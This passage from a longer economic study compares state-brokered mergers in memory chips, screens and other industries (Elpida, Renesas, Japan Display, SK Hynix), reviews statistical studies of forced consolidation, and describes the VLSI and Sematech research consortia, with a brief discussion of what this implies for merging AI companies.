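MITI could spend years trying to merge Japan's carmakers because they kept growing in the meantime. Makers of memory chips and phone screens have much less time. Elpida and Japan Display, Japanese companies formed by merging rivals in these industries, became expensive failures. SK Hynix, which came out of a forced merger in South Korea, nearly failed but now leads the world in memory for AI chips.

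### Why delay is costly

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips hold the data a computer or phone is working on. One maker's chips can usually replace another's, so buyers choose mainly on price, and prices fall quickly once several makers reach mass production. If a new chip's price halves every year, a factory that opens nine months late will earn about 40 percent less over its life than one that opens on time, although it costs as much to build.

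Real prices are less regular. The price of one standard chip fell from $5.95 to $1.75 in about nine months of 2007, according to Columbia Business School's *Hynix Semiconductor* (2008), which records a talk by two bankers who had helped rescue Hynix.

Each generation of chips also needs a more expensive factory. Hitachi said Elpida's first would cost about 160 billion yen. 谷, in *DRAM 1社，システムLSI 3グループ体制の発足*, puts Elpida's sales in the year to March 2002 at only about 100 billion yen. A company often has to build during a slump to have chips ready when prices recover, so it needs owners or lenders who will commit money quickly while it is making losses.

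### Elpida

Japanese companies made about 80 percent of the world's DRAM in the late 1980s, but Korean and American rivals overtook them in the 1990s. *90年代後半の日本半導体産業の特色* reports that the world market shrank from $40.8 billion in 1995 to $13 billion in 1998, and that Japanese chipmakers lost 1 trillion yen in those years. In December 1999 NEC and Hitachi put their DRAM businesses into an equally owned joint company, later renamed Elpida Memory.

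The state probably did not broker this merger. *Collapse of Elpida Tarnishes Hopes for Industrial Policy Revival* states that MITI strongly backed it, but gives no example of pressure or money. Hitachi's (1999) announcement gave only commercial reasons, such as faster development and a stronger brand. NEC's president later said that he and Hitachi's president had simply shaken hands on it. A journalist cited by 谷 thought that the two chip divisions had prepared the deal earlier, after Hitachi decided it could not continue alone. These two accounts differ on who in the companies made the decision, but neither describes the ministry as involved.

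A 1999 law offered help to companies that restructured, but *2000年代の産業再生政策* (渡邊 and 武田, 2021) describes it as support for changes that firms undertook themselves. Official encouragement was also not enough to make these companies merge. In December 2002 the ministry, by then called METI, asked Hitachi, NEC and Fujitsu to consider combining their telecommunications equipment businesses, but the talks did not lead to a merger.

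NEC hoped that pooling its money with Hitachi's would make Elpida one of the world's three largest DRAM makers, while Hitachi wanted to limit its own risk. When Elpida needed money for its first factory in 2000, the plan was for each parent to contribute 25 billion yen. Hitachi hesitated, and by the time they settled on 10 billion each, the market had passed its peak.

In September 2001 Elpida postponed installing the factory's equipment from December 2001 to September 2002. Elpida's *Postponement of Start of Operation at New Front-end Manufacturing Plant* (2001) attributed the delay to the collapse in the market and the uncertainty after the terrorist attacks in the United States. 谷 attributes it to the wishes of Elpida's parents, NEC and Hitachi, and reports that Elpida's managers complained about the delay because prices recovered early in 2002 and the company had too little to sell. NEC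 and Hitachi together had 15 percent of the world market in 1999 and had hoped to reach 25 percent. Elpida's share was down to 8.5 percent by 2001, and The Shashi's *Elpida Memory* puts it at about 4 percent in 2002.

Elpida improved when its parent companies gave up some control. Yukio Sakamoto, who had spent most of his career at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, became president in November 2002. Before taking the job, he obtained authority to approve investments of up to 10 billion yen himself. He also found outside investors, including Intel. In 2003 Elpida took over Mitsubishi Electric's DRAM business, which had lost money and held only 2.6 percent of the world market (The Japan Times' *Lone maker may emerge from latest chip talks* (2002)). By 2009 Elpida was the world's third-largest DRAM maker.

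### The rescue and bankruptcy

The financial crisis of 2008 cut demand just after DRAM makers had expanded. Elpida lost 178.9 billion yen in the year to March 2009, and that June the government approved a rescue. The Japan Times (2009) put the expected total at 160 billion yen:

| Source | Billion yen |
|---|---|
| Shares bought by the state-owned Development Bank of Japan | 30 |
| Loans from the same bank | 10 |
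| Loans from a group of banks | 100 |
| Investment from Taiwan Memory, a company set up by Taiwan's government | 20 |

The government promised to cover 50 to 80 percent of any loss on the Development Bank's investment, so taxpayers could lose up to 24 billion yen on the shares. Supporters argued that Japanese manufacturers would become less competitive if they could buy chips only from Samsung and Hynix, according to IndustryWeek's *Elpida Receives $1.7 Billion Rescue* (2009). Hiromichi Shirakawa, an economist at Credit Suisse, warned that protecting particular companies could delay a reorganisation the industry needed.

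The planned alliance with Taiwan Memory never happened, and on 27 February 2012 Elpida filed for bankruptcy protection. It owed 448 billion yen, which made its bankruptcy the largest in the history of Japanese manufacturing (Taipei Times (2012)). Tech Wire Asia's *Japanese Chipmaker Elpida Files for Bankruptcy* (2012) attributes the bankruptcy to falling prices, competition from Samsung, and floods in Thailand that had reduced demand. The strong yen also hurt Elpida.

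Sakamoto later said his worst mistake was making the Development Bank Elpida's main bank for the sake of 30 billion yen. According to The Shashi's *Taking ¥30bn of state preferred shares under the Industrial Revitalisation Act (2009)*, he thought that a commercial bank would otherwise have stepped in, and that banks with enough money at stake could not have let Elpida fail. But the rescue already included about 100 billion yen in loans from a group of banks, so they did have a lot of money at stake.

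The court approved the sale of Elpida to the American company Micron for 200 billion yen, which roughly doubled Micron's share of the DRAM market (Taipei Times, 2013). Micron still makes DRAM at Elpida's Hiroshima factory and has received Japanese subsidies to expand it. Japan lost its national champion but kept much of the production that the rescue was supposed to protect.

### Renesas

Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric combined most of their other chip businesses in 2003 to form Renesas, which merged with NEC's chip company in 2010. The merged company was one of the largest makers of microcontrollers, the small computers that control car engines, brakes and household appliances. It inherited too many factories and products from its three parent companies and lost money every year until its rescue.

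In 2013 the state-backed Innovation Network Corporation of Japan (INCJ) and eight of Renesas's customers, including Toyota, invested 150 billion yen in the company. INCJ received more than two-thirds of the shares. The three parents, which together had owned about 90 percent, could no longer block changes. A new chief executive from outside the company closed or sold factories, and Renesas left the mobile phone chip market to concentrate on cars and industrial equipment. It became profitable and later bought several American and British chip designers. INCJ sold its last shares in 2023, having made a large profit.

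The 2010 merger had not solved these problems by itself. Renesas recovered once it had a single controlling owner that was willing to close duplicate operations. Microcontrollers were also an easier product than DRAM, because a carmaker designs its electronics around a particular microcontroller and may keep buying it for many years. This gave Renesas a few years to reorganise. The company still takes large risks, and in 2025 it made a heavy loss on money it had advanced to Wolfspeed, an American supplier.

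### Japan Display

INCJ also controlled Japan Display, with much worse results. The fund formed the company in April 2012 by combining the small and medium-sized screen businesses of Sony, Toshiba and Hitachi. It paid for most of the company and owned 70 percent of it, so this merger was clearly state-brokered.

All three businesses made liquid crystal displays (LCDs), which need a light behind them. Phone makers were starting to switch to OLED screens, in which each pixel produces its own light. Samsung had been making OLED phone screens for years, but Japan Display kept investing in LCDs, partly because Apple, its largest customer, wanted them. Apple accounted for more than half of Japan Display's sales in the late 2010s and had advanced much of the money for a new LCD factory at Hakusan. The factory opened in December 2016, and less than a year later Apple launched its first OLED iPhone,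 with screens from Samsung. Japan Display did not sell OLED screens until 2019, when it began supplying them for watches.

In 2015 INCJ put the OLED research of Sony and Panasonic into a separate company, JOLED. The fund then had one company making a product that was going out of date and another developing its replacement. JOLED printed OLED material onto screens, a method that was supposed to be cheaper, but it never produced enough to cover its costs. It filed for bankruptcy protection in March 2023 with debts of about 34 billion yen.

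Japan Display has not made an annual profit since it went public in 2014. INCJ eventually sold all its shares in the company. Laoyaoba, a Chinese electronics news site, reported that the fund had provided 462 billion yen in investment and loans and lost 154.7 billion of it. Investors who bought at the 2014 offer price of 900 yen did worse, holding shares worth 10 to 20 yen by the time INCJ left.

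Japan Display lost another 78.2 billion yen in the year to March 2025, according to Quartr's *Japan Display (6740) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. It had developed its own method of making OLED screens but decided to stop producing them itself, and wrote off 20.4 billion yen, mostly for equipment (Simply Wall St). Apple now accounts for only about 16 percent of sales, slightly less than the car parts maker Denso (Envalith).

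The company is now much smaller. After it closed its Mobara factory, its sales for April to September 2026 fell by a third to 44.5 billion yen, and it lost 7 billion yen. *JDI Reports Smaller Net Loss for April-Sept* (2026) adds that its assets once again exceed its debts, which removes the immediate danger that the Tokyo exchange will delist it. It does not expect an operating profit before the year to March 2028, according to Quartr's *Japan Display (6740) Q4 2026 earnings summary*.

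### Hyundai, LG and SK Hynix

The South Korean government forced Hyundai and LG to merge their chip businesses. After the financial crisis of 1997, it wanted the largest chaebol to stop investing in the same industries. Under the agreement of December 1998, Hyundai and LG were to split ownership of the merged chip company seven to three, and a consultant's assessment would decide which of them ran it. The American consultancy Arthur D. Little chose Hyundai. Computable's *LG Semicon spartelt tegen in fusieproces* (1998) reported that LG refused to accept this and that the government threatened financial sanctions. LG's chip company announced that it would sue the consultants (Computable's *Banken weigeren kredietverlening aan tegenstribbelend LG Semicon* (1999)), but gave in after its banks cut off new credit.

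LG eventually sold its whole stake, for 2.56 trillion won according to SK hynix. Columbia Business School gives a total price of 6.1 trillion won for a business worth only 1.3 trillion, and says the cash part alone was twice the business's book value. The two prices are consistent if most of the difference was debt that Hyundai took over. Robert Fallon, who later ran Hyundai's main bank, said Hyundai should have protested but the political pressure was too intense.

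The merged company, renamed Hynix in 2001, owed almost $14 billion. DRAM prices then collapsed, and the company lost nearly $2.5 billion in 2001. The government and the creditors wanted to sell it to Micron, but the board unanimously rejected Micron's offer in 2002. Eui-Jei Woo, who was then appointed chief executive by the creditors, said the directors thought the offer undervalued the company's products, factories and customers.

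More than 130 creditors took control of Hynix. They wrote off or exchanged for shares a total of $7 billion of debt, and came to own 82 percent of the company. Foreign governments regarded much of the banks' support as a subsidy. The United States imposed duties of almost 45 percent on Hynix's chips, the European Union imposed duties of 34 percent, and Japan also investigated the support (METI).

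Hynix sold its headquarters in Seoul and every business except memory. Its engineers adapted old equipment to make new chips, so it spent 400 billion won on equipment while its rivals spent 750 billion. It also set up a $2 billion factory in China with the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics and local financing. Hynix contributed only $250 million in cash, plus equipment worth the same amount, and received two-thirds of the output. In 2006 it made a record profit of more than $2 billion.

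The creditors then appointed a former trade ministry official to run Hynix, and he expanded it as prices fell. By January 2009 the company needed another rescue, which consisted of 500 billion won in new loans, 300 billion won in new shares and more time to repay 1.8 trillion won of existing debt.

In February 2012, the month Elpida went bankrupt, the telecommunications company SK Telecom bought 21 percent of Hynix for about 3.4 trillion won and took control. The next year the company, renamed SK Hynix, introduced high-bandwidth memory, which stacks DRAM chips so that a processor can read much more data at once. This memory had limited uses at first, but AI chips need it in large quantities, and SK Hynix became the main supplier to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. In 2025 SK Hynix overtook Samsung in DRAM sales for the first time.

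### How much the Korean merger explains

The merger may have helped Hynix survive. It created the world's second-largest DRAM maker, with 17 percent of the market to Samsung's 19 percent, and smaller makers such as Germany's Qimonda later disappeared. Hynix's size also meant that its creditors would lose more if they closed it. But the merger was one of the main reasons Hynix needed rescuing. Euromoney's *Korea* found that the merger had "sowed the seeds of trouble" by leaving the company with too much debt, and credited the recovery entirely to the restructuring.

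The company's lead in AI memory is much harder to credit to the merger. High-bandwidth memory appeared 14 years later, under an owner that had taken no part in the merger. The government had also supported the proposed sale to Micron, which would have ended Hynix as an independent Korean company. Without the merger, Hyundai would have entered the slump of 2001 with less debt and might have been able to buy LG's factories cheaply, or both companies might have failed.

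Samsung led the DRAM market for three decades without merging with a large domestic rival. Micron grew partly by buying weaker competitors, including Elpida, at prices it chose to pay. The industry would probably have ended up with only a few producers even without government intervention, though not necessarily the same ones.

### Comparing the four companies

| Company | State's role in the merger | Who controlled investment | Main products | Position in 2026 |
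|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elpida | Encouragement at most | Two equal parents, then its own managers | DRAM | Part of Micron since 2013 |
| Renesas | No clear role in the mergers, but led the rescue | Three parents, then a state fund | Microcontrollers and other chips | Recovered, and independent of the fund |
| Japan Display | Organised and largely paid for it | A state fund, then a private investor | LCD screens | Small and still losing money |
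| SK Hynix | Forced it through the banks | Hyundai, then creditors, then SK | DRAM and flash memory | World leader in AI memory |

Elpida and Hynix began with similar shares of the DRAM market, 15 and 17 percent, so size alone does not explain why their results differed so much. Elpida's parents were richer, but DRAM was a small part of their business and they could do without it. Hynix was nearly bankrupt and had sold its other businesses, so it had to succeed in memory. By 2001 Hynix had 14.5 percent of the market and Elpida had 8.5. Control over investment explains these early years better than it explains Elpida's bankruptcy, which came almost a decade after Sakamoto took charge.

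INCJ held a controlling stake in both Renesas and Japan Display, so having one owner was not enough either. Renesas sold many kinds of chips to many customers, and could drop its worst products and keep the rest. Japan Display's partners all brought the same technology, so the merger gave it more LCD factories just before its main customer began to move away from LCDs. Merging a strong company with a weak one might have worked better, but none of the four mergers tested this, because all the partners had recently lost money or were deeply in debt.

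How the Hynix merger looks also depends on when it is judged. It looked like a mistake in 2002, a success in 2006 and a mistake again in early 2009. Elpida also recovered in the mid-2000s, but it ran out of money in 2012, shortly before the market improved. Micron's acquisition of Elpida left one fewer large producer to start a price war, which benefited SK Hynix, among others.

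## Statistical studies of consolidation

Statistical studies try to estimate the effects of mergers by comparing many merged organisations with similar ones that stayed separate. The history of one company, such as Hynix, cannot show what would have happened without a merger. Some of the most useful studies cover Chinese cigarette makers, English hospitals, Japanese banks and American defence contractors.

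### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Comparing firms' results before and after a merger is the simplest way to judge it, but this can mislead because governments often merge firms that are already in decline and might have got worse anyway. Economists call this selection bias, because the firms selected for merger differ from the rest in ways that affect their later results.

A difference-in-differences estimate is the change in a merged group minus the change in a comparison group. Suppose two shipyards together build 100 ships a year, then merge, and three years later build only 90. If similar yards that stayed separate went from 100 ships to 85 over the same period, the estimated effect of the merger is a gain of five ships a year, even though the merged yards' output fell by ten. Selection bias can make a merger look too good, because a government may step in after an unusually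 bad year, when the firms might have recovered without its help.

The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the merger, so researchers usually check whether the groups' trends matched in earlier years. The merger must also leave the comparison group unaffected, so close rivals are unsuitable. In the three-firm example of the merger paradox, the partners lost 112.5 and the outsider gained 393.75. A researcher who used the outsider as the comparison group would put the partners' loss at 506.25, the sum of the two changes.

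### Forced closures of Chinese cigarette makers

In May 2002 China's tobacco regulator ordered state-owned cigarette makers producing fewer than 100,000 cases a year to close, and encouraged those producing fewer than 300,000 to merge with larger firms. It wanted greater scale and efficiency. The number of makers fell from 340 in 1999 to 167 in 2006. Only the closures were compulsory, so this was more a forced consolidation than a forced merger.

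Rubens (2023), in *Market Structure, Oligopsony Power, and Productivity*, studied how the closures affected the remaining cigarette makers and the farmers who supplied them. Farmers could normally sell tobacco leaf only within their own county, so each county was a separate market. Using data on 257 firms from 1999 to 2006, Rubens compared makers in counties that had at least one firm below the closure limit with makers in counties that had none.

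After 2002, spending on leaf per cigarette fell by 50 percent in the affected counties relative to the others. Factory workers' pay did not clearly change. Farmers had fewer buyers in their county, and most could not easily switch crops or move to a city. Rubens estimates that an extra unit of leaf was typically worth about twice what the cigarette maker paid for it, and that the closures raised this ratio by 37 percent on average.

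The closures did not bring the efficiency the regulator wanted. The average maker's productivity fell by 5 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. But when Rubens weighted makers by their number of workers, productivity in the affected provinces fell by 42 percent relative to other provinces, because production shifted towards less productive makers. Total cigarette output there fell by 38 percent. A maker that dominates its local leaf market can push down the price of leaf by buying less, so the surviving firms had a reason to hold back production.

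A fall in the price of tobacco leaf can look like a rise in productivity. Suppose a cigarette factory spends 60 yuan on leaf and 40 on labour to make 100 packs. If the price of leaf halves, the factory makes the same 100 packs for 70 yuan, and its output per yuan rises by 43 percent although it uses the same amount of leaf and labour. Rubens found that a standard method, which treats leaf as interchangeable with labour and machinery, would have shown a productivity gain from the closures.

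The same problem could affect the evidence on China's central enterprises. In a 2015 study of the state sector, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song attributed a fifth of China's productivity growth between 1998 and 2007 to a reform that closed or privatised small state firms and merged large ones into groups. Rubens suggests that lower prices paid to suppliers may explain part of such gains. Hsieh and Song's estimate also combines the effects of mergers, closures, privatisation and new state firms, so it does not isolate the effect of SASAC's mergers.

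Rubens's figures depend on a model too. The data did not include leaf prices, so Rubens inferred them by assuming that every cigarette contained the same amount of leaf and that each maker's quality stayed constant. Measurements of Chinese brands support the first assumption. *Market structure, oligopsony power and productivity* (Rubens 2020), an earlier draft, estimated that the ratio widened by 28 percent instead of 37. The productivity results are less secure than those on leaf, because productivity in the two groups of counties had not moved as closely together before 2002.

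### Merging weak hospitals and banks

After the 1997 election, Britain's Labour government used mergers to deal with hospitals that missed their financial or waiting-time targets. By 2006, 112 of England's roughly 223 general hospitals had merged. The health department decided on the mergers and expected to save money mainly on management.

Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper (2012), in *Can governments do it better?*, followed about 100 of these hospitals from two years before the department approved each merger to four years after. They matched each one with three hospitals that never merged and were similar in size, finances and local health. The matches came from outside the hospital's local market, so the merger was unlikely to affect them.

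Gaynor and colleagues argue that politics often explains why similar hospitals did not merge. Hospital closures are unpopular, and members of parliament had most to gain from fighting them where elections were close. The merged hospitals did have fewer closely contested seats nearby than their matches. Some hospitals may therefore have avoided merging for reasons unrelated to how well a merger would have worked.

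After the mergers, admissions, staff and beds were about 11 to 12 percent lower than in the matched hospitals. Spending fell by less, and the share spent on agency staff rose by about a third, which suggests hospitals were replacing some permanent employees with temporary ones. By the fourth year, the merged hospitals' deficit had reached nearly £3 million. They treated no more patients per employee, and waiting times rose. Death rates rose for stroke patients but did not change for heart attack patients.

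One of these results depended heavily on the comparison group. When Gaynor and colleagues compared merged hospitals with every hospital that never merged, the merged hospitals appeared to treat about 8 percent more patients per employee by the fourth year. This gain disappeared when they used matched hospitals instead.

The stroke result is less certain than the rest, because the study tested so many measures that one may have worsened by chance. Matching cannot account for things nobody recorded, such as bad management. The department wanted to remove spare capacity, so the fall in beds was partly a success. The growing deficits are harder to defend, because the mergers were supposed to reduce the deficits that most of the hospitals already had.

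Japan's government used mergers to deal with weak banks in the 1920s. The Bank Law of 1927 required most banks to have at least one million yen in capital within five years. In 1928, 807 of the country's 1,407 ordinary banks fell short, and the government did not always let them raise the money themselves. Many had to merge or close.

Okazaki and Sawada (2004), in *Effects of bank consolidation promotion policy*, examined 164 mergers between 1927 and 1932. They counted a merger as promoted by the policy if at least one partner was below the minimum. By this definition, 128 mergers were promoted by the policy and the banks had chosen the other 36 for business reasons. They compared the merged banks with banks that had not merged.

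Within about two years of merging, banks had attracted 6.5 percent more deposits than banks that had not merged. Japan had no deposit insurance, and savers probably thought larger banks were safer. Banks that merged in 1927, during a financial crisis, gained over 20 percent more deposits, but those that merged in 1929 or later gained no clear advantage. The effect on deposits was statistically significant only for the promoted mergers.

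The promoted mergers also reduced profit as a share of assets, while the voluntary ones did not. Profits fell most when more than two banks merged, when no partner was dominant, or when the partners had branches in the same places. Closing overlapping branches could have saved money, but the promoted mergers closed fewer than one branch each on average in the first two years, compared with more than three for the voluntary mergers.

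These results do not prove that compulsion lowered profits, because the promoted mergers involved smaller and weaker banks. Before the mergers, the acquired banks had lent 1.51 times their deposits in promoted mergers, compared with 1.18 times in voluntary ones. Some banks below the minimum might also have merged without the law. Even if compulsion did lower profits, the government wanted to prevent bank runs and may reasonably have thought that this was worth some lost profit.

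### The Last Supper and American defence

At the 1993 "Last Supper", the Pentagon encouraged its contractors to merge but did not order them to. Accounts differ on how hard William Perry pushed. A 1997 *Washington Post* article said he urged the companies to combine, which goes further than Mullins's account.

Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995. In 1997, Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought Hughes Aircraft and the defence business of Texas Instruments. The Pentagon later reported that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which deal directly with the government, had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five. That count includes only the largest companies, and many smaller firms still hold contracts. The five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract spending rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent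 in 2000.

The share of Pentagon contracts awarded competitively rose from 70.5 percent in 1990 to 77.4 percent in 2000, but the government also changed its purchasing rules in those years, so the rise alone cannot show whether the mergers harmed competition. Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, therefore compared 97 product markets, from guided missiles to medical services, between 1985 and 2001. The mergers affected some of these markets much more than others.

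Carril and Duggan measured concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares. By this measure, a merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises concentration by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*², or 2*ab*. In guided missiles, Lockheed had 21.62 percent of the market and Martin Marietta 4.86 percent, so the expected increase was 2 × 0.2162 × 0.0486, or about 0.021. In weapons, Martin Marietta had 20.68 percent but Lockheed only 0.02 percent, so the merger should have barely changed concentration. If the mergers reduced competition, it should have fallen more in missiles than in weapons.

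Carril and Duggan found that a merger of two firms that each held 10 percent of a market raised the share of money the Pentagon spent without competition, or after a single bid, by about 7 percentage points from an average of 42 percent. It also raised the share spent through cost-plus contracts by about 5 points from an average of 15 percent. They found no similar changes in the markets that the blocked merger of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman would have concentrated, which makes it less likely that firms merged because they already expected competition to weaken.

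Costs did not clearly rise. Spending fell in the markets that became more concentrated, and the Pentagon had to modify fewer contracts. Carril and Duggan also compared 194 major weapons programmes and estimated that costs at merged contractors were 1.6 percent higher than they would have been without the mergers. But the margin of error runs from about 9 percent lower to 13 percent higher, so a substantial increase is still possible. They also found no clear evidence of the large savings that the Pentagon had expected from restructuring.

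The contract data do not record how many items the Pentagon bought or how good they were, so lower spending might mean fewer purchases instead of lower prices. If merged firms raised their prices, their rivals may have done the same, which would hide the increase in a comparison between them. Carril and Duggan think the Pentagon kept prices down because it was the main customer and contractors depended on it for future orders, but they do not test this explanation directly.

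### Voluntary mergers and support for competing firms

British studies from the period of the IRC cover mostly voluntary mergers. In *Disappointing Marriage* (1977), Geoffrey Meeks examined more than 200 mergers of listed companies from the 1960s and early 1970s. Profitability relative to the rest of the industry usually fell in the years after a merger. This might not mean the companies became less efficient, because buyers often bid after unusually good years that would not have lasted, and paying more than book value for assets can lower the reported return on them.

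In *Mergers and Economic Performance* (1980), Keith Cowling and several co-authors avoided some of these accounting problems by studying a small number of mergers in detail and measuring how much labour, material and capital the firms used per unit of output. They found no general gain in efficiency. Their sample was too small to show how often mergers fail, but their results agree with those of Meeks, who used a different method.

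In *Industrial Policy and Competition* (2015), Philippe Aghion and co-authors studied large and medium-sized Chinese manufacturers between 1998 and 2007. Subsidies and tax breaks were associated with faster productivity growth when they went to more competitive industries or were spread across more firms. Officials may have picked industries that were about to grow anyway, so this does not prove that the support caused the growth. The study did not examine mergers, but it suggests that a government can help an industry without choosing a single champion.

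### Imposed and encouraged mergers compared

The table separates consolidation that a government imposed from mergers that firms chose, with or without official encouragement.

| Outcome | Imposed | Encouraged or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Cigarettes: lower across affected provinces. Hospitals: no gain | British companies: no general gain |
| Profitability | Japanese banks: lower | Japanese banks: no clear change. British companies: usually lower |
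| Prices | Tobacco leaf: about 50% lower. Cigarettes at the factory: 31% lower | Japanese steel: about 0.8% higher. Defence: not observed |
| Innovation | Not measured | Not measured |
| Public cost | Hospitals: larger deficits | Defence: no clear change |

The fall in factory prices for cigarettes did not necessarily help smokers, because a state wholesaler bought all the cigarettes and set the price it paid.

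Imposed consolidation has a worse record than voluntary consolidation in these studies, but most of the comparisons are across different industries and countries. Only the Japanese bank study compares imposed and voluntary mergers in the same industry and period, and the banks in its promoted mergers were weaker to begin with. The best efficiency result comes from Nippon Steel, whose two predecessors wanted to merge, though the size of its savings is uncertain.

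Imposed mergers may do worse partly because firms tend to choose partners with which they can save money, whereas a government may choose a firm that needs rescuing. The British studies show that mergers chosen by the firms themselves do not always succeed either.

### How far the results apply to frontier technology

Cigarettes hardly changed between 1999 and 2006, and the regulator's main question was how cheaply factories could make them. Companies at the frontier of a technology, by contrast, don't yet know which design will work. None of these merger studies tests Nelson's argument for parallel research, which depends on this uncertainty. A merger could cut costs for several years and still delay the next important invention.

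The studies also cover short periods. Rubens followed cigarette makers for about four years after the closures, and Okazaki and Sawada followed banks for two or three years after each merger. A new combat aircraft can take more than a decade to develop, so the effects of losing a design team might not appear until long after such a study ended.

Defence is the closest of these industries to frontier technology, but its results may not apply where the government is a minor customer. The Pentagon is the only American buyer of many weapons and can punish a contractor that overcharges. AI companies sell to businesses and the public worldwide, most of whom lack that power. The lack of a clear cost increase in defence is therefore weak evidence that AI prices would stay low if several of these companies merged.

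Merging the main employers of a rare kind of engineer could hold down pay, just as closing cigarette makers in China held down the price of tobacco leaf. The effect should be smaller, because engineers can move to another industry or country more easily than Chinese farmers could leave farming. But specialists with few other employers would still lose bargaining power, and some might leave the field.

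A merger of several leading technology companies of similar size may also run into the difficulties Japanese banks had in combining. The banks did worst when several merged at once without a dominant partner, as these companies would. The companies might find it even harder, since they would have to agree on which lines of research to continue as well as which offices to close.

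## Programme evaluations: joint research without merger

Unlike merged companies, members of a research consortium have to agree only on the work they share. A typical consortium does research that all its members need but none sells, such as finding ways to draw finer circuits on silicon. The members pay for the work and lend researchers, then use the results in competing products.

Japan encouraged joint research through a 1961 law that let companies form research associations and write off three-quarters of the cost of experimental equipment within three years. Hane (1990), in *Government-Promoted Collective Research and Development in Japan*, counted 107 associations by May 1988. Most early associations had no shared laboratory, so members divided the topics among their own laboratories.

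Two later consortia went further and put rivals' researchers in the same building. The table shows how the consortia divided the work, based on Sakakibara's *From Imitation to Innovation* (1983) and Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996).

| | VLSI project, Japan | Sematech, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five makers of computers and chips | 14 chipmakers |
| Shared work | Basic methods of making chips | Manufacturing methods, later equipment |
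| Separate work | Products, and most applied research | Chip design, sales and most research |
| Staff | About 100 researchers, mostly on loan | About 400 technical staff, 220 of them on loan |
| Results | The association held patents | Members had exclusive use for two years at first |
| Public money | About 40 percent, in repayable loans | Just under half, in matching funds |

### The VLSI project

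In 1975 Japanese computer makers expected IBM to launch a computer using very-large-scale integrated (VLSI) chips, which fit many more circuits on each piece of silicon. Tomisaburo Hashimoto, a leader of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, complained that Japan had too many computer makers to cope with IBM. Sakakibara credits the party with the idea of a joint laboratory, while the National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations* credits officials at MITI and its electronics laboratory. The companies disliked the plan for a joint laboratory but wanted the funding that came with it.

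The project ran from 1976 to 1980 and cost 70 to 73 billion yen, or roughly $290 million. Sakakibara and METI both put the state's share at about 40 percent. The National Academies put it at 60 percent, possibly confusing it with the companies' share. The chairman of Texas Instruments said his company alone spent as much as the whole project.

Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric formed one group, and NEC and Toshiba formed another. Each group did applied research at its members' own sites, and the joint laboratory worked on what the association called "common and basic technology". The companies took about a year to choose the laboratory's topics and half a year to agree on a site. *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) reports that they settled on a wing of NEC's research centre, with a separate entrance and dining room so that NEC would not benefit from being so close.

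Three of the laboratory's six teams worked on drawing finer circuits, and engineers from Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba led one each. Toshiba's team included people from other companies, but most of its members came from Toshiba. The laboratory's manager, Yasuo Tarui, chose the researchers himself and asked the companies to lend them. Their employers continued to assess their performance, and all the researchers returned to them when the project ended. Masato Nebashi, the retired MITI official who ran the association, spent many evenings drinking with the researchers to get them to talk to each other.

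The project developed machines that used electron beams to draw lines one micrometre wide or less, and found out how carbon and oxygen affect the quality of silicon. It produced more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Only 16 percent of the applications came from inventors at different companies working together. Tarui thought this was significant cooperation, but most inventors worked alone or with colleagues from their own company.

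### How much the project explains

METI reports that Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988. It also reports that products using the project's results brought in more than 2.2 trillion yen in the five years from 1983. These figures do not show what the companies would have sold without the project.

The project's main technical bet, that chipmakers would need electron beams in the 1980s, was premature. Sigurdson points out that manufacturers kept improving the existing method, which prints circuits with light. He gives other reasons for Japan's success, including good quality control and the money large electrical companies could draw from their other businesses.

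Some company insiders told Sigurdson that only the equipment makers had benefited. Nikon and Canon, which supplied the project but had no right to its results, later dominated the market for machines that print circuits. The import share of Japan's market for chipmaking equipment also fell, from 70–80 percent early in the project to about 50 percent in 1980. If the insiders are right, the project may still have helped chipmakers indirectly, by giving them better suppliers at home.

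Japan set up several more chip consortia from the mid-1990s. The first eight projects at one of them, ASET, led to 246 patent applications, according to the National Academies. But Japanese companies kept losing ground in memory chips. By then one of their main problems was slow investment, as at Elpida, and joint research could not fix that.

### Sematech

American chipmakers formed Sematech, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", in August 1987, partly in response to the VLSI project. Its members included IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments. The Defense Department, worried about depending on foreign chips, contributed up to $100 million of its annual budget of about $200 million. Sematech admitted only American-owned companies and could not sell chips itself.

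Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $20 million would therefore have paid 5 percent, and one with sales of $3 billion only 0.5 percent. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers.

Sematech originally planned to develop manufacturing methods at its own plant in Austin, Texas. But its members competed on how well they made chips, so they had reason to keep their best methods to themselves. Members could agree more easily on improving equipment, because they all had to buy it. Spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half the budget. Micron and LSI Logic left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that Sematech was giving cash to equipment companies instead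 of developing more advanced ways to make chips.

The members also had to decide how much outsiders should benefit. At first, an equipment maker that developed a machine with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. This protected the members' investment, but the equipment makers lost customers. Sematech dropped the rule in 1991 after equipment makers and non-members protested. Members kept the right to buy new machines six to nine months before anyone else.

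Federal funding ended in fiscal 1996. Flamm and Wang note in *SEMATECH Revisited* that the members then contributed more than they had before. Sematech also began to work with foreign companies, and reorganised itself as International Sematech in 1999. The members' willingness to pay is good evidence that they found the consortium useful, but it also raises the question of whether they had needed the subsidy.

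American chipmakers recovered in these years, but Irwin and Klenow are reluctant to credit Sematech. The dollar had weakened, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors, in which American companies were stronger.

### Less duplication or less effort

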